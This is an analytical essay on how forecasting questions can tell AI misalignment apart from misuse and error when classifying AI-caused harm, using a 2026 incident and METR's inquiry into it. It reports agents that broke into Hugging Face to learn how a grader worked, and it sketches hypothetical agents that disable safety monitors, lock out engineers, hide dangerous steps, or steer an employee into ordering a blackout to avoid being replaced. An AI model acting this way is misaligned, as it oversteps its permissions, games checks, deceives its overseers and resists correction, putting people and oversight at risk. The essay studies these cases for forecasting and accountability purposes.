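Hugging Face, the victim, could not have corrected the mistake alone. Its forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but a criminal's agent could have left much the same traces. Only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning. If the agents had belonged to a company that kept quiet, the attack might still look like an ordinary crime.

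The accepted motive changed too. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal answers to the exercises. The reports of 26 August, more than six weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out, established that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. This didn't change the category, but it could have changed the answer to a question about the agents' goal.

### Three investigators and six days

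Wijk and colleagues, a team of three, conducted the outside inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at normal prices.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' later break-ins into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. A company might well want to include that question because the answer could shift some of the blame to the test, but it was also reasonable to ask, given how many of the tasks were impossible.

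The agreed scope excluded three things METR would normally want to know:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training

The investigators also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, during which the investigators received about 280 transcripts, most of them only after asking for more. They reported that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. After a second visit, they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that had written them, but succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then collected about 1,200 transcripts, including some duplicates of the earlier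 ones, and invited the investigators back a third time. By the end, they had a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board.

If the inquiry had ended on schedule, a panel relying on it would have had less than a third of the evidence, and OpenAI had selected that portion by searching for signs of the intrusion. It might have been enough to see that no person ordered the attack, but it would have been a poor basis for estimating how many agents knew they were out of bounds or for concluding that none had tried to deceive people.

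### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, including details of the main model's training, but not a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI's feedback also led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

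Critics objected that no other industry would call this independent. They pointed out that OpenAI could edit the report and could refuse to invite the same people back after the next incident. Some also thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Several of these critics praised the investigators' work and directed their complaints at OpenAI.

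The investigators had partly anticipated the charge. They wrote that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also said OpenAI had answered their questions openly and provided more data when they asked, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

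The arrangement matters less for the category than for most other questions about the incident. The critics are right about the power OpenAI had, and an investigator who hopes to return has a reason to be gentle. But two of the seven agreed questions were about the agents' instructions and reasoning, which a resolver needs most, and the answers embarrassed OpenAI. If the company had used its influence to protect itself, it would be unlikely to have left in the passages where its agents admitted they had no permission.

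The narrow scope is a bigger problem for questions that exclude negligence. A resolver would want to know how badly OpenAI monitored its agents, and most of the evidence on that comes from OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The two reports don't confirm each other on monitoring, even though they came out on the same day.

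METR's later agreements vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, though METR changed some wording and clarified its methodology after Anthropic's feedback. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions.

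The second agreement is more useful to a resolver, even though it led to more redaction. A panel that knows a conclusion rests on hidden evidence can give it less weight, or ask whether someone else has seen that evidence. Under a veto, the panel might never learn that an unfavourable report existed.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR published its own proposal on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Under the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, developers would log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

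The first part of an investigation would establish what the agents did and why, including whether they deceived people or worked together. The second would look for the cause in training, such as particular training runs that may have rewarded the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could publish the basic facts sooner.

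Most forecasting questions need only the first part, since they don't ask how an agent came to be misaligned. The second part would help with harder cases, such as a model that someone may have deliberately retrained to cause blackouts.

### Inquiries by governments

So far, no government has decided which category the 2026 incidents belong in. A question writer might expect an official inquiry to give the best answer, because a government can demand records that a developer would prefer to keep private.

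In October 2026, the European Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, revealed that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the companies' voluntarily released documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. A panel would probably have had to rely on those same documents.

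Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. As of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

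Even a completed investigation might not help a resolver much. The Commission would have to decide whether OpenAI broke its obligations, and it could fine the company for poor risk assessment without deciding whether the agents were misaligned or merely mistaken. If it dropped the case because of the research exemption, someone might mistake that for a finding that nothing had gone wrong with the AI.

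On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", at which METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The subcommittee chose the word "rogue" before it heard any of the evidence, so question writers who accept "a government report" as proof should probably exclude the titles and opening remarks of hearings.

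### Who gains from each label

Almost everyone who can supply evidence would prefer some labels to others. A developer may prefer "misuse", because it focuses attention on a criminal, or "test error", because that sounds easy to fix. Anthropic's first account of its incidents in July mostly blamed the test set-up, a judgement the company later withdrew.

But developers have conflicting interests in how an incident is classified. OpenAI called its agents misaligned within weeks, although it could have said much more about the faulty exercises. The label may even have helped OpenAI a little, because it implied that the agents had acted against the company's wishes and made OpenAI look less like a company that hacks its rivals. A developer may also gain from making its AI look more independent than it was, as critics suspected Anthropic of doing in 2025.

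A user who ordered the harm can try to avoid punishment by blaming the AI, and the operator may have its own reason to agree. After the grid blackout, the company might support the employee's story if its insurance covers faulty software but not crimes by staff.

Safety advocates may prefer "misalignment", because an AI that turns on its operators supports the warnings they have given for years. They may also need incidents to justify their work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, but that money also makes it less dependent on the companies it investigates. And the Hugging Face report doesn't read like advocacy, since it includes findings in the agents' favour.

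A panel should still consider what interested parties say, because they often have the only evidence. It should give an admission more weight than an excuse, as with an agent's written reasoning, and ask for the underlying records when a label benefits the person who supplied it.

### How a panel's mistakes change a forecast

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is 10%. If one happens, there is a 40% chance that the cause is misalignment, a 40% chance that it is misuse and a 20% chance that it is error. A panel correctly recognises misalignment 70% of the time. It also mistakes misuse for misalignment 10% of the time, and error for misalignment 25% of the time. All these numbers are invented. The chance of a YES is:

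P(YES) = 0.10 × (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.10 × 0.37 = 3.7%

The table shows what this means for 1,000 possible futures, 100 of which contain a catastrophe.

| True cause | Futures | Panel decides it was misalignment (YES) | Panel decides it wasn't (NO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Misuse | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Error | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| All catastrophes | 100 | 37 | 63 |

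The 3.7% forecast is very close to the true 4% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment only because the panel's errors nearly cancel out. The panel misses 12 of the 40 real cases, so 30% of them resolve NO, and it wrongly includes nine others. Of the 37 futures that resolve YES, 28 (about 76%) really involve misalignment. A government that changed its policy after a YES would be responding to the wrong problem about a quarter of the time.

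The result also depends on how common each cause is. Suppose misuse causes 70% of catastrophes and misalignment only 10%, with error still at 20%. The panel would now produce a YES in 19 futures, and only seven of them (37%) would involve misalignment. If misuse comes to cause most AI catastrophes, a YES will be weaker evidence of misalignment, even if the panel is just as accurate.

Adding panel members helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of five experts independently recognised misalignment 70% of the time, a majority would recognise it about 84% of the time. But five experts who read the same redacted company report are likely to be misled together, so the panel might do little better than a single expert.

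A panel may also never report. Suppose the panel in the original example reaches a decision after only half of the catastrophes, whatever their cause. If the question resolves NO when the panel reaches no decision, the chance of a YES falls from 3.7% to 1.85%. Annulling the question in those cases seems fairer because it spares forecasters a score based on a wrong answer, but it raises the forecast only to 1.95%, since 50 futures drop out and 18.5 of the remaining 950 resolve YES. The 900 futures without a catastrophe still resolve NO, so under either rule, anyone who reads the forecast as the chance of a misalignment catastrophe will underestimate that chance by about half.

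## Wording for harms with mixed causes

Some harms have two causes, so a panel may be unable to pick one category even with every record. If an employee orders a short outage and the agent then locks out the engineers, both misuse and misalignment contributed to any resulting deaths. A question writer can either avoid separating the causes or decide in advance how to treat such cases.

### Questions that count every cause

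The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of LEAP, a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

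The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI by people. None of these five pathways is specific to misalignment. A power grid agent that switched off its safety monitor would probably have to be counted under infrastructure errors, and a hacking agent that obeyed a criminal would fit both cyberattacks and weaponisation. The ranking therefore doesn't show how to divide the 62% between misalignment and misuse.

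Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* uses an MIT definition of loss of life that covers "the use or misuse of a technology system". It resolves YES only if an official report or a major news organisation states that a deployed AI system was a primary cause of the deaths. Humans may share the responsibility, as long as the report doesn't blame the deaths solely on human error or non-AI equipment. In February 2026 the price was 73%, with six traders.

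One trader expected AI weapons to kill that many people within ten years. The wording helps here, because the resolver doesn't have to decide whether a drone strike is a use or a misuse of AI. But the market's creator also agreed to add up deaths from self-driving cars over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers, so the market could resolve YES because of a technology that had saved lives.

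FutureSearch, a startup that builds AI forecasters, gives a 59% chance that AI will "fall significantly out of alignment with human needs and goals" and do systemic damage by 2046. The question's definition of misalignment includes deliberate misuse at scale, AI-enabled concentration of power and the erosion of democracy, and FutureSearch says this breadth is why the figure is so high. It also cites the LEAP survey's 62–70% in support, although those forecasts cover errors and misuse too.

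The harm must still be "directly attributable to misalignment", and FutureSearch lowered its forecast partly because people might describe a future harm as human misuse. But the question counts large-scale misuse as misalignment, so that description shouldn't prevent a YES. FutureSearch seems to have used this broad definition to raise its forecast and the ordinary meaning of misalignment to lower it. The forecast is even harder to interpret because a YES also requires broad agreement among researchers, governments and international bodies, and the question resolves NO if AI remains "broadly beneficial". It could therefore resolve NO even if a misaligned system did terrible damage in an otherwise prosperous world.

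Pooling the two causes in one question makes sense when the reader would do the same thing whatever the cause. A hospital preparing for blackouts needs the same generators whether a criminal or a disobedient AI agent opened the breakers. The resolver only has to count the deaths and establish that an AI was involved, and forecasters don't have to allow for the chance that a panel mistakes one cause for the other. But a government choosing between vetting users and improving oversight of models learns very little from the answer.

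Pooling also leaves open how much the AI must have contributed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speed-up of joint work by humans and AI, while those with low forecasts tended to read the phrase narrowly. The different readings may not have caused the gap in forecasts, since the optimists also rated AI's abilities more highly, but "AI-driven" is vague in the same way as "substantially assist".

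This will matter more as people use AI for more things. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk this century to AI. Some of the forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial on their own. If the first group is right, a question about "AI-related" catastrophes will cover nearly all catastrophes.

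### A second question about the cause

A writer can keep the pooled question and add a conditional one, which counts only if another event happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. For AI harms, the pooled question could be whether an AI system will kill at least 100 people by a certain date. The conditional question would be whether, if that happens, misalignment was the cause.

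Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 40% chance that misalignment would be the cause if one happened. Another gives 5% and 80%. Both imply a 4% chance of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, so they would give the same answer to a single question about that outcome. Asking the two questions separately shows that the first forecaster thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely, but thinks misalignment is half as likely to be the cause if one happens.

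Under the logarithmic rule, the scores on the two questions add up to the score on the combined event:

ln 0.10 + ln 0.40 = ln 0.04 ≈ −3.2

The second forecaster also scores −3.2 in total if a misaligned system causes the catastrophe. If a criminal causes it, the first forecaster scores ln 0.10 + ln 0.60, or about −2.8, and the second scores ln 0.05 + ln 0.20, or about −4.6. A single question on misalignment would have given both forecasters −0.04 for a correct NO, so nobody would have learned whose view of the causes was better.

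The disadvantage is that the second question usually closes without a score. If the first forecaster is right, this happens 90% of the time, which gives people little reason to think hard about the cause. Forecasters will also have almost no track record on such questions. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts among their remaining challenges.

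The second question also has to ask for a probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that asked language models how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and what its primary cause would be. The average probability was 10.2%. Rogue AI was the primary cause in 88% of answers, a competitive race to build AI in 10%, organisational failure in 1% and malicious use in 0% after rounding.

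Each answer named only one cause, so the product of 10.2% and 88%, about 9%, is not the models' estimate of the risk from rogue AI. A model that assigned a 51% chance to rogue AI being the cause and 49% to malicious use would name rogue AI every time. The causes also overlap, since a race between companies could lead one of them to release a rogue system.

Another option is to ask a separate question for each cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks, with separate forecasts for harm from misalignment incidents, cyber incidents and human-caused epidemics. The attack on Hugging Face would naturally be both a misalignment incident and a cyber incident, so adding such forecasts together could count the same harm twice unless the definitions prevent it.

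AIRO's main forecast is of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population and has AI as its "proximate cause". The models' median probability was 6% by 2050. Lawyers use "proximate cause" to mean a cause close enough to the harm to justify holding someone liable, but the phrase doesn't settle mixed cases by itself. If an agent obeys an order to kill people, the agent's actions are closest to the deaths, but a court would be more interested in the person who gave the order.

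### Options for "mixed" and "undetermined"

A question with several options can give mixed and unclear cases their own answers. The probabilities must add up to 100%, as in this invented forecast:

| Option | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 90% |
| Misuse | 3% |
| Misalignment | 2.5% |
| Error | 1% |
| Mixed: misuse and misalignment | 1.5% |
| Undetermined | 2% |

Readers can add up the probabilities of the options that matter to them. The chance that misalignment plays a part is at least 4% (2.5% + 1.5%), and 6% if every undetermined case also involves misalignment. A YES/NO question that resolves NO for lack of proof would combine the undetermined 2% with the real NOs, so readers couldn't tell how wide the range was.

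The question should define "mixed", because someone was careless before almost any disaster, and a resolver who counts negligence could choose that option almost every time. The option should require both a human instruction to cause harm and an action by the AI that the human didn't want. The resolver must still decide whether that action contributed enough to the harm. For example, if an agent carries out a massacre on request and also deletes an unrelated file, the deletion is misbehavior but didn't contribute to the deaths.

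An "Undetermined" option is risky because a resolver who is short of time, or who dislikes arguing with traders, can choose it the day after the event. The question text should allow it only after a fixed date, late enough that investigators have had a reasonable chance to publish.

### Letting a split panel give a split answer

If seven of ten panel members blame misalignment, a question can resolve at 70% instead of YES. This records how far the panel agreed, whereas a majority vote would produce a YES for both a six-to-four split and a unanimous panel.

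One way to score such a question is by squared error, where the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast f and the panel's share s. The expected penalty is:

E[(f − s)²] = (f − E[s])² + Var(s)

The forecaster can't change the variance of the share, so the best forecast is the expected share, f = E[s], which makes the first term zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks the share of the panel that blames misalignment is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 90%. The best forecast is the average, 50%, even though the forecaster doesn't expect an even split and sees only a one-in-three chance that most of the panel will blame misalignment.

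An expected share is the fraction of experts expected to vote for misalignment as the cause. It can be far from the probability that misalignment was the cause. If all ten experts think misalignment is 60% likely and each votes for the more likely cause, the share is 100%. The expected share also differs from the probability that the panel will name misalignment as the cause, and from the fraction of the deaths that misalignment caused.

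The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem. It asked LEAP's experts what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030, then reported their average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* discusses the mistake. The institute reworded its report to say, for example, that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose a particular scenario. It defended the method, saying it could reward accurate forecasts of a vote even if some people found the idea unintuitive.

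A question's wording can prevent most of the confusion between what a panel will conclude and what is true. A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's second wave asked what percentage of the panel's experts would agree that something was a serious limitation of AI. Readers are unlikely to mistake a forecast of that percentage for the probability that the limitation is real. A question on AI harm could likewise ask, "What share of the panel will blame misalignment?"

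### What annulment does to a forecast

The possibility of annulment changes the best forecast from the moment a question opens, even though annulment looks like the most cautious choice for an unclear case because nobody gains or loses. Eterevsky's market on Manifold uses annulment for incidents its rules don't cover.

Take a conditional question that opens once a catastrophe has happened and asks whether misalignment caused it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it resolves YES, a 20% chance of NO and a 50% chance of N/A. Annulled forecasts have no penalty, so under squared error the expected penalty is:

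0.30 × (1 − f)² + 0.20 × f² + 0.50 × 0

This is lowest when f = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%. The best forecast is twice the 30% chance of a YES because it excludes outcomes with a combined probability of 50%.

There is no good reason to expect the annulled cases to have the same mix of causes as the others, so 60% may not be the true chance of misalignment. If misaligned agents tend to destroy their logs, perhaps 80% of the annulled cases would involve misalignment, and the true figure would be 30% + 40% = 70%. If criminals tend to destroy the logs instead, perhaps 20% of the annulled cases would involve misalignment, and the true figure would be 40%. Forecasters who knew this would still do best by entering 60%.

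The effect nearly disappears if the question covers the catastrophe as well as its cause. In the earlier panel example, annulling half of the catastrophes raised the forecast only from 1.85% to 1.95%. A writer who splits a question into a pooled part and a conditional part therefore needs to be much more careful about annulment than one who doesn't.

Forecasts would be easier to interpret if they also gave the chance of annulment. A reader who sees 60% next to a 50% chance of N/A can work out that a YES has a 30% chance, and that the true chance of misalignment lies between 30% and 80%. In markets, annulment also returns people's bets, so after a blackout, traders who expect to lose have a good reason to argue that the evidence is unclear.

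### A draft for the grid blackout

The following example wording is for the invented blackout that killed 120 people. Its questions come in a fixed order and can be answered from records.

> **Before 1 January 2031, will an AI agent go beyond its orders and cause a power cut that kills at least 100 people?** This question resolves YES if, on the balance of evidence published before 1 January 2033, (a) at least 100 people died within 30 days because of a power cut that an AI agent caused or made worse; (b) the agent took a step that no order to do harm covered and that its developer, operator and user did not want, and that step caused at least 100 deaths that would not otherwise have happened; and (c) the agent concealed the step, got round a control, resisted correction, or continued after a clear sign that it lacked permission. Otherwise, or if the evidence has not settled the answer by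 then, it resolves NO. Knowingly accepting harm counts as ordering it, as does building or training the agent to do harm. Instructions that an outsider hid in material the agent read also count as orders, unless the agent recognised them as an outsider's. The resolver must identify who gave any such order and what target, kind and scale of harm it covered. A person's approval makes a step wanted only if the agent had described the step plainly. Neither human carelessness nor an agent's belief that the grid was a simulation changes the answer. An account that benefits the party giving it counts only if records or outside investigators support it.

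The second and third questions come early because the resolver needs to know an agent's instructions to tell whether it exceeded them. Their answers don't decide the resolution by themselves, so a criminal order no longer prevents all later harm from counting as misalignment. The fifth question separates misalignment from error without requiring malice. An agent that misreads a sensor may also do something nobody wanted, but it doesn't knowingly bypass anyone to do it.

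The two extra years allow for investigations that start late or go to court. Defaulting to NO makes the forecast understate the risk of misalignment, but it avoids the problems with annulment. A companion question that uses only the first step would give the pooled risk, and a third could cover whether the evidence will be good enough to settle the rest.

| The blackout | Order to harm? | Unwanted step? | Concealed, resisted or continued? | Result |
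|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee orders it and the agent obeys | Yes, from the employee | No | Not needed | NO |
| An outsider hides instructions in a weather bulletin and the agent is fooled | Yes, from the outsider | No | Not needed | NO |
| The agent switches off a safety monitor | No | Yes | Yes | YES |
| The agent misreads a sensor | No | Yes | No | NO |
| An engineer approves a plan in which the agent buried the dangerous step | No | Yes | Yes | YES |
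| An employee orders a short cut and the agent locks out the engineers | Yes, from the employee | Yes | Yes | YES, if the lockout caused at least 100 of the deaths |

The last condition should be easy to meet in this example, because a ten-minute outage in one district would probably have killed very few people. The condition would be much harder to meet if the employee had ordered a six-hour outage and the agent had extended it to nine.

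The draft wording still fails when an AI persuades a human to order the harm it already wants. Suppose the agent wants the blackout, perhaps because it would stop the company from replacing the agent. It spends weeks persuading an unhappy employee that only a regional blackout will force the directors to fix a dangerous grid. The employee finally orders one, knowing that people may die, and the agent does exactly as it is told. The resolver finds an order from a named person that covers everything the agent did, so the question resolves NO.

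Asking who first suggested the harm would not fix the draft, because the agent can suggest it first even in a plain case of misuse. For example, an employee who wants revenge might ask the agent for ideas and choose a blackout from its list. The chat logs from the last few days before the blackout might look much the same if the agent had steered the employee toward it. To tell the two cases apart, the resolver would have to decide whether the agent was steering the employee or answering a request. That requires judging the agent's aims, which the draft was supposed to avoid.
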